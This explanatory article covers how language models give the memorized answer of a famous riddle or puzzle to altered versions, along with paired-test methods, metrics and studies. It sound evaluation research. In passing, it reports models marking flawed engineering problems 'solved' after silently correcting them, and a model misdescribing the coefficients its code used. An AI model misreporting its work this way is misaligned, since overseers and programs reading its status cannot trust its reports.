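# How AI models mistake new cases for famous examples in their training data

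## What does it mean for a model to answer a famous case instead of the one it was given?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give the answer to a well-known question when the user has asked a similar question with a different answer. The standard illustration is a riddle about a surgeon. In the version a reader sent to The Problem Site's *Ask Professor Puzzler* (2016), Mr. Smith and his son have a car accident, Mr. Smith dies, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle catches people who assume that surgeons are men. The columnist, who first heard it in the early 1970s, thought it was slowly going out of use because more people now see the answer quickly.

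A user of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral AI, typed in a version of the riddle with no puzzle left in it. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he cannot operate because the boy is his son, and the user asks how this is possible. This version has no crash and no dead father, and the right answer is in the question. In the conversation, which is on a public Mistral AI page, the chatbot called this a classic riddle about stereotypes and replied that the surgeon is the boy's mother. One conversation doesn't show how often this happens, which researchers have studied separately in medical ethics and other fields. The strongest reasoning models of 2026, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, avoid many of the mistakes that earlier ones made.

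An *exemplar* is a case, object, puzzle or fact that appears often enough in a model's training data for the model to have memorized it, such as the Smith riddle or the Adidas logo. The *canonical answer* is the right answer for the exemplar, which is "the mother" for the riddle and "three stripes" for the logo. An *altered case* is a familiar input that someone has changed so that the canonical answer is wrong. Papers often call it a counterfactual. *Exemplar substitution* is the error a model makes when it gives the canonical answer to an input that differs from the exemplar in a way that changes the answer.

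That last condition matters because a model can answer purely from memory and still be right. If Mr. Smith becomes Mr. Jones, for example, the surgeon is still the mother. A model can also answer an altered case correctly but repeat parts of the exemplar that no longer apply. In a message-board thread, *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, a user changed the riddle so that the mother dies in the crash. ChatGPT correctly answered that the surgeon is the father, but then explained that the twist lies in our assumption that surgeons are male. That explanation fits the old riddle but makes no sense here, because the surgeon is male. This does not count as exemplar substitution, since the answer is right, but the old riddle evidently shaped the reply.

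It seems fair to overlook small slips in a riddle and answer the one the person meant, and people do this all the time. The question sent to Professor Puzzler had mistakes in grammar and punctuation, but the columnist recognized the riddle and answered it. It is much harder to accept that Le Chat was only repairing a botched riddle, because nobody types "emphatically male" by accident.

### Two sources for an answer

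A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training the model works through an enormous body of text. At each point an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that fix its behaviour) so that this token becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training lowers the total of

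−log P(next token | text so far, weights)

over the whole body of text. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers then train chatbots further, to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but the basic operation stays the same.

The two items to the right of the bar, the weights and the prompt, are the two sources of an answer. Text repeated many times in training tends to shape the weights, although they contain no list of facts that anyone could read off. Many copies of the surgeon riddle make "mother" a very probable continuation of any similar text. Researchers call this the model's *prior*, meaning how probable training has made each continuation before the model takes account of the details of the input. The prompt is the text that the user supplies. In ordinary use the weights do not change during a conversation, so only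 the prompt can supply the information that this particular surgeon is a man.

Usually the prompt agrees with the model's prior from training, or the prompt is vague and the prior usefully fills the gap. Exemplar substitution occurs when the two conflict and the model follows the prior, even though the prompt should have determined the answer.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model processes together with the tokens of the question. The picture is therefore part of the prompt, and the prior can override it just as it can override a sentence. If someone edits a photograph to give a dog a fifth leg, a VLM may still answer that the dog has four.

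### Errors that resemble it

In exemplar substitution, a model takes its answer from the old case, but every sentence of the reply may be new. This differs from reproducing training text word for word, which models can also do and which is often what the user wanted, as with a poem.

Answering a famous case also differs from invention, which people usually call hallucination. A model that cites a court decision no court ever issued has no source case behind its answer, whereas "the mother" is the correct answer to another question. A tester who knows the exemplar can therefore write down the expected wrong answer before running the test.

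Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In the surgeon case, sycophancy would favor the correct answer, since the user has just said that the surgeon is the father, but the chatbot contradicts this. The two errors are harder to tell apart when the user also suggests the familiar answer. If someone uploads the picture of the five-legged dog and writes "four legs, right?", the model may say "yes" because the user suggested it or because dogs usually have four legs, and we can't tell which from the "yes" alone.

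Test questions sometimes leak into training data. This contamination is a fault in the test, because a model that has memorized the answers gets a score that overstates its ability. If someone then changes the questions, the same memory can lower the score through exemplar substitution, with the model answering the original question instead of the changed one.

### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists have described a similar failure in people. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave volunteers arithmetic problems about water jars. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* works through an early one, in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills B, pours from it into A until A is full, which leaves 106, and then fills C from B twice, which leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C.

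Several more problems yield to the same recipe. Then come two for which the recipe still works but a one-step method works as well, and after them one that only the one-step method can solve. A Japanese paper on the task, *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), prints the whole 1942 series, including these four:

| Jars A, B, C | Target | Long method, B − A − 2C | One-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
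| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42, which is wrong | A − C = 25 |

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants missed the short method on the two problems that could be solved with either the practised method or the short one. On the last problem in the table, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems. Some of those who failed said the task was impossible. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, after the German word for attitude, because a familiar method keeps people from finding a better or a correct one.

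Luchins found that college freshmen used the long method in 77% of cases on the first two problems that could be solved either way. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, made the fair objection that this is hardly a mistake, because a person who already has the recipe can apply it in a few seconds, and looking for a shorter way would probably take longer. The objection does not apply to the problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the recipe gives the wrong answer, 42.

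The number of practice problems seems to matter, although Luchins believed it made no difference beyond the first. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that offered a choice, compared with 27% after five practice problems and 7% after forty. On the problem where the recipe fails, 95% of the students with no practice succeeded, compared with 43% of those who had done forty practice problems. Oddly, everyone who had done five or ten solved it, whereas 64% failed in Luchins's study, but the groups averaged only about fourteen students each. The Japanese results show the same trend on the problems that offer a choice. In 1988, 27 of 39 students found the short method on both without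 practice, 21 of 49 after two practice problems, and 9 of 41 after four.

### How far the analogy goes

Luchins's jar experiment describes the pattern well and offers a good way to test for it. He compared practised and unpractised people on the same problem, and he included a problem on which the old method gives a wrong result. An altered riddle serves as that kind of problem for a language model. The term "mental set" also covers experience from long before the test. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* defines it as the harm from earlier exposure to similar problems, whether before the experiment or during it.

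Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory describes a psychological process that sounds like exemplar substitution. As Bilalić and colleagues summarize it, each encounter with a problem leaves a trace in memory. At the next encounter, a person tries to retrieve an old solution while also working the problem out, and uses whichever answer comes first. As traces accumulate, the retrieved answer comes first more often. Language models can behave similarly, but only experiments on networks can show whether anything like this happens inside them.

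Another difference is that Luchins's volunteers acquired their habit in a few minutes, from a handful of problems in the same session, whereas a model acquires its habit during training. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* draws this distinction for people, between a short-term mental set that comes from recent practice and a long-term one that comes from expertise. A model's habit is closer to the long-term set, so chess players are probably a better comparison than Luchins's volunteers.

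Scientific American describes an experiment in which five expert chess players studied a position that allowed both the well-known smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar checkmate in three. After 37 seconds on average, all five insisted that the smothered mate was the fastest. An infrared camera showed that their eyes stayed on the squares of the familiar solution even while they believed they were looking for another. When the experimenters showed them a position where only the three-move mate worked, they found it easily.

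This last result points to the biggest gap in the analogy. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it. So skilled people get stuck mainly when the familiar answer is good enough, whereas in exemplar substitution the familiar answer is wrong by definition. Bilalić and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in stronger players. The same might be true of stronger models, but studies of chess players can't establish that.

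### An early transfer to language models

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) applied the term Einstellung to language models in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*. They collected 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Each puzzle, called a wall, has sixteen clues that contestants must sort into four groups of four, and the setters plant false leads. In one wall, Castro belongs with Canal Street and Darlinghurst as the name of a gay village, but Churchill and Marx are also among the clues and wrongly suggest a group of historical figures.

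Human contestants solved 285 of the 494 walls in the test set. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved seven at best. To see how much red herrings contributed to GPT-4's poor result, Alavi Naeini and colleagues randomly swapped groups between walls, which keeps the groups intact but removes most of the red herrings. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 then found 595 of the 1,976 groups, up from 239. The researchers also built a version without red herrings from a dictionary database, and GPT-4 solved 471 of those walls. The swapped walls are better evidence of the red herrings' effect, because the dictionary groups are synonyms and plain categories, which require far less knowledge of British culture.

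The walls were on public fan sites, so their solutions could have been in the models' training data. Alavi Naeini and colleagues thought this unlikely, given the low scores. If they are right, GPT-4 had not memorized the walls, and the false leads came from the prompt itself, where some clues are easy to group wrongly. Their result is therefore related to exemplar substitution but different from it, because in exemplar substitution the wrong answer is the right answer to a specific case that the model has memorized.

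## How can this error be told apart from other errors and measured?

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color? The answer to this well-known puzzle is no. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changes the 13 to 15. The answer is then clearly yes, because the 15 purple chameleons can each meet one of the 15 yellow ones, and both turn maroon.

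If a model answers "no" to the new version, we can't tell why from the answer alone. It may have given the old puzzle's answer, or it may have guessed because it can't solve such problems. If it did fall back on the old puzzle, it may have overlooked the change, taken it for a typing error, or understood it but drifted back to the familiar solution.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that a single score can hide very different errors. Yang and Wang gave 14 models mechanics problems with a contradiction built in. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The other data imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Three of the models failed to reject this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside and marked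 the problem as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on it. These problems aren't famous, so the models had no well-known answer to fall back on, but wrong answers to altered riddles are just as hard to interpret.

### The paired test

A *paired test* gives the same model a familiar case and an altered version of it. The tester starts with a case that the model probably knows, such as a riddle found on many websites, and confirms that the model solves it. If the model can't solve the original, we can learn little from its failure on the altered version.

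The tester then makes the smallest edit that changes the answer. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a set of paired original and altered problems in Chinese. Their annotators had to keep each altered problem as similar to the original as possible, while making sure it had only one reasonable answer and needed a different idea to solve. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Changing only the speeds would not work, because the old formula would still give the right answer.

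Researchers should also test the altered cases on people, since a confusing edit could mislead anyone. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles and gave both versions to 100 people and nine models. People got 80.5% of the altered riddles right, while the models, running without extended reasoning, averaged 50.7%. Some of the altered riddles had a clever answer that was also logically valid. The researchers counted such answers as correct, but the main findings also held when they did not. Medical cases need doctors to check them, and for *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four physicians review 1,500 of their pairs.

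Finally, the tester writes down the canonical answer in advance and sorts every reply to the altered case into correct, canonical or other. Canonical replies are the most convincing evidence of this error when the canonical answer is hard to reach by accident. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered one condition in each of a set of atmospheric-science problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Before testing, they worked out the number that the usual method would give. In the clearest case, seven of the nine model configurations returned exactly that number, which a guess would hardly ever produce. This does not show that the models remembered a particular textbook problem, because a habit of using the standard formula would produce the same number.

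### Four measures and a worked example

Researchers summarize the results of a paired test in several ways:

accuracy gap = share of familiar cases solved − share of altered cases solved

canonical-answer rate = altered cases given the canonical answer ÷ all altered cases

canonical share of errors = altered cases given the canonical answer ÷ altered cases answered wrongly

trap rate = pairs with the familiar case solved and the canonical answer repeated on the altered case ÷ pairs with the familiar case solved

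Suppose a model works through 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| Familiar case | Altered case: correct | Altered case: canonical answer | Altered case: other wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Not solved | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| All pairs | 54 | 32 | 14 | 100 |

The model solves 90 familiar cases and 54 altered ones, so the accuracy gap is 36 percentage points. It gives the canonical answer to 32 of the 100 altered cases, a canonical-answer rate of 32%. Those 32 answers are about 70% of its 46 errors on altered cases, which is the canonical share of errors. The trap rate is based only on the 90 pairs in the first row. The model repeats the familiar answer in 30 of them, so the trap rate is 33%.

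The accuracy gap is the easiest of these measures to compute but the least informative. A second model might also solve 90 familiar cases and 54 altered ones, but give the canonical answer only 4 times and some other wrong answer 42 times. Its gap would again be 36 points, but its canonical share of errors would be only 9%. Something other than memory probably makes the altered cases hard for this model.

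The trap rate, as Chen and colleagues define it, comes closest to measuring exemplar substitution because it leaves out cases that the model could not solve in the first place. Ran and colleagues count any failure on the altered case, provided that the model solved the original. By their definition, the first model above would score 40/90, or 44%, instead of 33%. The real models they tested scored between 3% and 36%, but these figures cannot be compared directly with trap rates under Chen and colleagues' narrower definition.

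Trap rates are also hard to compare between models because they may be based on different pairs. A weak model may solve only the 20 easiest familiar cases, so its trap rate is based on those 20 pairs, while a strong model's is based on nearly all the pairs. Yang and Wang dealt with a similar problem by also comparing models on only the pairs whose valid version both models had solved.

Chance matters too. On a question with four options, one of them the canonical answer, a model that guesses at random picks the canonical answer a quarter of the time, and it makes up a third of the model's errors. On a yes-or-no question like the chameleon puzzle, every wrong answer is the canonical one, so the canonical share of errors means nothing. Ran and colleagues correct four-option accuracy for guessing with the standard formula

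corrected accuracy = (p − 1/4) ÷ (1 − 1/4)

where p is the observed accuracy. A score of 57% on such a test shrinks to about 43%. It is usually better to let the model answer freely, if the tester can still grade the replies.

Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get the right answer on one try and the canonical answer on the next. Fascendini and colleagues therefore put each riddle to each model ten times, and Yan and colleagues asked five times. Repetition gives a better estimate of how a model handles a particular riddle, but thirty riddles asked ten times each are still a sample of only thirty riddles.

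### Checking for missing skill and missed changes

Even a model that solves the original may lack a skill the altered case needs. Malek and colleagues tested this with a new story that has the same logic as the altered case. In their version of the chameleon puzzle, when two fans of different clubs among Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea meet, both switch to the third club. There are 31 Spurs fans and 31 Arsenal fans, so the solution is the same as with equal numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. If a model solves the football version but not the altered chameleon puzzle, the familiar wording probably caused the failure.

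They ran this comparison on 64 puzzles, and all nine models did better with the new stories. Here are four of them, with the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Same logic, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

GPT-4o scored 19 points higher when the story was changed, so the familiar wording clearly hurt it. But it still got 48% of the new stories wrong, and the old wording can't have caused those errors directly. The model may have lacked the skill, or it may have recognized the old puzzle in the story about football fans. Someone looking only at the accuracy gap would have blamed memory for all of GPT-4o's 25-point loss. They would also have missed the effect on o3, which did slightly better on the altered puzzles than on the originals but better still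 with new stories.

A milder control keeps the case and removes only its name. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in questions about altered pictures and found almost no change, which suggests that the picture was enough to trigger the familiar answer.

The tester can also check separately whether the model noticed the change. *VLind-Bench* (2024), a test for vision-language models, includes altered pictures such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Before testing whether a model relies on memory, it checks that the model accepts a true statement about the same picture ("There is the Statue of Liberty") and rejects a false one ("There is umbrella"). This rules out models that can't make out the picture at all. But a model could recognize the statue and still not notice the sword, so a question about the sword would be a better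 check for our purpose.

With text, a tester can look in the model's reasoning for signs that it understood the new condition. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge this. They then computed

accuracy given perception = correct solutions that took in the condition ÷ all solutions that took in the condition

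On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognized the changed condition in 82% of its solutions, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. But those solutions were correct 49% of the time for QwQ-32B and 59% for the chat model. This suggests that the reasoning model more often recognized the condition and then overrode it. The evidence is thin, since the test used only 34 problems and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of around seven points.

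### Is the model only correcting a typing error?

One objection to all these tests is that the model may be trying to help by correcting what it takes to be a typing error. That is hard to believe in the case of the "emphatically male" surgeon, but someone could easily type 15 instead of 13. The small edits that make a paired test clean also make a typing error more plausible.

Yan and colleagues tested whether models were merely correcting what they took to be typing errors. They added a notice that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning. If models had only been correcting typing errors, the notice should have removed most of the failures, but the average score on the altered problems rose only from about 21 to 26 out of 100. The same models had averaged 73 on the originals.

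The objection may partly hold for some models. OpenAI's o1 improved from 30 to 41 on the altered problems when given the notice, but this doesn't prove that it had been correcting errors, because the notice also gives the model a reason to read the wording carefully. The notice also made some models worse at ordinary problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the altered problems rose from 21 to 32, but its score on the originals fell from 82 to 44, and this fall accounts for most of the drop in its accuracy gap from 61 points to 13. Yan and colleagues found that the notice often made models too strict, so that they would, for example, question the definition of "fairness" when asked whether a game was fair.

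A model's reasoning sometimes shows it treating a clear instruction as a mistake, which is hard to call helpful. Jang and colleagues altered the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and stated that "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". A model took that sentence for a typo and solved the original puzzle.

A model that corrects a problem openly is different from one that does so without saying so. In Yang and Wang's first round of tests, three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. According to AI raters and a check of the numbers, in 11 of those 12 replies the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would treat the original problem as solved.

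The replies a model can choose from also affect the results. Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. So to test whether a model detects a change, testers should give it a natural way to report it. They should also keep scoring the unaltered cases to check whether the new format makes the model worse at solving them.

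### Reading the reasoning for the old puzzle

Reasoning text can reveal the point at which a model goes back to the familiar case. Sometimes the model names the old puzzle outright. More often, steps from the old solution simply start to appear. Jang and colleagues measured this by comparing each paragraph of the reasoning with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. They converted the texts into vectors and calculated how similar these were. Their contamination ratio is

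paragraphs closer to the original solution ÷ all paragraphs

Accuracy barely fell until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In wrong solutions, the old material also became more common as the reasoning went on. A brief mention of the old puzzle is therefore weak evidence of substitution, since a model may bring it up to rule it out.

Malek and colleagues had people read the models' solutions to altered puzzles. The readers found material wrongly recalled from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions, 13 of which still reached the right answer. They found it in 38 of o1's solutions, 6 of which reached the right answer. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it supported this with parts of the proof that the original was impossible and never showed how the goal could be reached. Checking only the final answer would not have revealed the original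 puzzle's influence.

The text can also show that a model detected a problem before it went wrong. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that most reasoning models noted very early that a question with missing information might be unsolvable. In such cases, the error comes from how the model responds after detecting the problem.

This kind of evidence has limits. Automatic labeling of reasoning steps can be rough, and in Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), *PHANTOM RECALL*, it matched human labeling only 71% of the time. A model's account of its own work may also be false. On an air-pollution problem, Ran and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 said it had used one standard set of coefficients while its code used another. A model that names the old puzzle just before giving its answer is probably relying on memory, but the words alone don't prove it.

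### When nobody can inspect the training data

Most AI companies do not publish their training data, so a tester usually can't check whether it includes a particular riddle. The tester can instead ask the model to recite the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which is very hard to do without having been trained on the text.

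They then compared recall with accuracy for each riddle. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). An odds ratio above 1 means that the odds of a right answer rise with recall, and one below 1 means that they fall. This pattern is better evidence of the error than a low average score on altered riddles, because general weakness at riddles should lower scores on both versions. However, a model that fails to recite a riddle may still know its answer, so the recitation test can confirm memory but can't rule it out.

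Without such a test, a wrong answer can show that the model didn't derive it from the information given, but not where it came from. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed examples from UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. If a model's answer contradicts what the remaining examples imply, the model can't have derived it from them. It may have remembered the published answer or carried over a pattern from a widely used language. The paper suggests writing new puzzles in extinct languages to separate these explanations.

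The absence of a drop in accuracy is equally hard to interpret. Ran and colleagues changed the numbers in their ordinary problems and recalculated the answers, so that a memorized textbook answer would be wrong. They found no significant loss of accuracy in any configuration. They rightly treat this as a limit on how much familiarity could have helped, rather than proof that it didn't help.

Altered cases also become less useful as tests after they are published. Malek, Yan and their colleagues put their pairs online, and a model that trains on an altered riddle and its answer can memorize them. A correct reply then no longer shows that the model read the question carefully. In principle, the model could even make the reverse error and give the altered riddle's answer to someone who asks the original. Testers can keep some pairs private, or write new alterations of the same riddle and check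 whether the model does worse on those. New alterations are easier to produce in mechanics, where Yang and Wang generate problems from templates with adjustable values, than for riddles, where someone has to think of a new twist.

### When models agree for another reason

Several models can give the same unexpected answer without all having memorized it, as Hou and Tang show in their November 2026 study, *Many Solutions, One Answer*. They took 48 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a public collection in which clues determine who lives in which house and, say, which sport each person likes. Each puzzle originally had exactly one solution. Hou and Tang removed clues until two, three or four solutions were valid, told the models that any of these was acceptable, and asked about each puzzle 32 times.

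On puzzles with four valid solutions, each model tended to repeat one of them. Its most common answer made up 65–78% of its valid replies, compared with about 35% if it had chosen at random. (The chance figure is above 25% because, in a small sample, one answer usually comes up more often than the others by luck.) Any two of the three main models also shared a most common answer on 66–77% of the puzzles, compared with about 39% by chance.

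Memory of the published solutions would explain this neatly, but the favorites were mostly not the published solutions. Of 119 shared favorites, only 39 were the original answer, or 33%, and chance alone would have produced about 42%. Hou and Tang also shuffled the clues and lists in the puzzles and compared how often each model gave the original solution with a forecast that assumed no special preference for it:

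| Model | Original solution's share, above or below forecast (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.51 | −4.59 to 5.72 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.05 | −6.33 to 6.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.60 | −4.58 to 5.65 |

All three intervals include zero, so the study found no measurable preference for the original solution. A small preference of up to five or six points remains possible.

Hou and Tang attribute the shared favorites to models searching in a similar order and reporting the first solution they reach. In one of their simpler puzzles, five items, E1 to E5, must each take a different value from V1 to V5. The facts leave only V4 for E4, while E1 can take V1 or V3. A solver who starts with the item that has the fewest options fills in E4, then tries V1 for E1 because it is listed first. That works, and the other values follow. If the puzzle lists the values in reverse order, the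 same solver tries V3 first and reaches the other valid solution. Two solvers who work this way would match each other on each version without having seen either before.

The models' answers often fit this pattern. Hou and Tang wrote new puzzles of this kind and looked at those where a search that starts with the fewest options leads to a different solution than one that goes from E1 to E5. Between 42% and 48% of replies matched the fewest-options search, and 11–16% matched the E1-to-E5 search. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, reversing the order in which the values were listed moved replies toward the newly predicted solution by 33–41 points. The models could still find the other solutions, since they usually did so when an added clue singled one out.

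Even after shuffling, the search order did not explain all of the preference on ZebraLogic. Hou and Tang describe the models' answers, not how the models compute them. They also don't know whether the models had seen the puzzles in training, so the study can't show that models resist a solution they have memorized. The study did not test exemplar substitution itself, because the original solution was still correct.

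Paired tests should vary the layout of a case as well as its story. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) varied the layout by mirroring puzzle boards from left to right and top to bottom, which leaves the logic unchanged. If mirroring the board changes which solution a model favors, the layout at least partly explains its choice.

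## What happens when a famous puzzle is changed?

Malek and colleagues, who altered the chameleon puzzle, also made easier versions of 97 well-known puzzles from websites such as Wikipedia and Math is Fun. Editors changed as few words as possible, so each puzzle still looked like the original but had an obvious answer. A model that can solve the original should have no trouble with the easier version, unless it answers the original instead.

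One of the original puzzles starts with 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person to walk past opens them all, and the second closes every second one. The third stops at every third locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. The fourth does this at every fourth locker, and so on until 100 people have walked past. How many lockers are open at the end?

Counting how often each locker changes solves the puzzle. Locker 12 changes when persons 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 walk past, because those numbers divide 12. They form pairs that multiply to 12 (1 × 12, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4), so the locker changes an even number of times and ends up closed. Square numbers are the exception because one divisor pairs with itself, as 4 does for 16. Locker 16 therefore changes five times (for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and ends up open. There are ten square numbers from 1 to 100, so ten lockers are open.

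In the altered version, only the first two people walk past. Every second locker is closed, so the answer is 50. Malek and colleagues report that Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

### What the wrong answers look like

The locker reply is a pure case of exemplar substitution. Other replies borrow from the old puzzle without repeating its answer. In one original puzzle, four people who weigh 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg must cross a river with 20 kg of supplies, in a boat that carries 100 kg. That takes nine crossings, since someone has to bring the boat back each time. The editors raised the limit to 300 kg, so everyone fits in at once.

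Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that the load was 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then said that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg" and produced a plan with five crossings, which is the wrong number for both versions. The plan kept the original puzzle's back-and-forth crossings but used the bigger boat, sending 170 kg across in one trip.

OpenAI's o1 once answered an altered puzzle with the answer to a different puzzle. A man is in a dark room with 21 blue, 15 black and 17 red socks. The original puzzle asks how many he must take to be sure of a black pair. (The answer is 40. Malek and colleagues print 38, but the first 38 socks could all be blue or red.) The altered version asks only how many he needs to have one for each foot, which is two. The model answered four, the number he must take to be sure of two socks of the same color, which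 is what another popular puzzle asks.

Sometimes a model changes the facts of a puzzle to fit the old answer. An old riddle asks how many ducks there are if one duck has two ahead of it, one has two behind it and one is in the middle. The answer is three ducks in a line. An edited version has a chicken with two ducks ahead of it, two behind it and one to its left, which makes five ducks. The o1 model still answered three, and explained that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

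It matters that people read the solutions, because a program that searched only for the canonical answer would miss the river and sock replies. The o1 model got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong. Readers found a near-copy of the original solution in 22 of those replies and other material from the original puzzle in another 10. GPT-4o got 78 wrong, with 31 near-copies and 32 replies that contained other material from the original puzzle. For both models, about four in five wrong replies included something from the original puzzle or its solution.

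### Scores on the trivial versions

All ten models did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the difference in points:

| Model | Original | Made trivial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
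| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

In their text, Malek and colleagues give the range of gaps as 9.1 to 54 points, which doesn't match these scores. The table covers only models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

Every model did better when a puzzle kept the same logic but had a new story, as in the football fans example. Gemini 2.0 Flash even scored slightly higher on the new stories (70%) than on the famous originals (67%).

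Two features of the method probably widened these differences. The editors were told to check that large models still got each altered puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if they didn't. By contrast, the researchers kept a new story only if the model that wrote it could then solve it. So the altered puzzles are harder for models than a random selection of edits would be, and the new stories are probably easier. The results show that edits of this kind are easy to find, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user who changes a puzzle would get the wrong answer. Newer models may also have an advantage, because an edit that fooled Gemini 1.5 Pro won't necessarily fool a later model.

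### PHANTOM RECALL

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues started from 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, changing numbers, constraints or other details so that the answer changed. In one, a man has to measure out four liters, and one of his jugs already holds exactly four. They gave the variants to eleven models. Among the six proprietary ones, o3 solved 89, Gemini 2.5 Pro 87, Claude Sonnet 4 81, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69 and GPT-4o 44. The other five were open models, which the researchers also tested with a longer, structured prompt:

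| Model | Correct out of 149 | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 40 | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Oddly, the small Qwen model solved 30 more variants than GPT-4o. People graded the proprietary models' answers and a program graded the open models', but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since the program's grades matched people's about 96% of the time.

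Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that the best models were nearly perfect on the 25 originals, but give no table of those scores. Without one, readers can't work out a trap rate or even an accuracy gap for each model. The omission matters most for the small open models, which may not have known all the originals.

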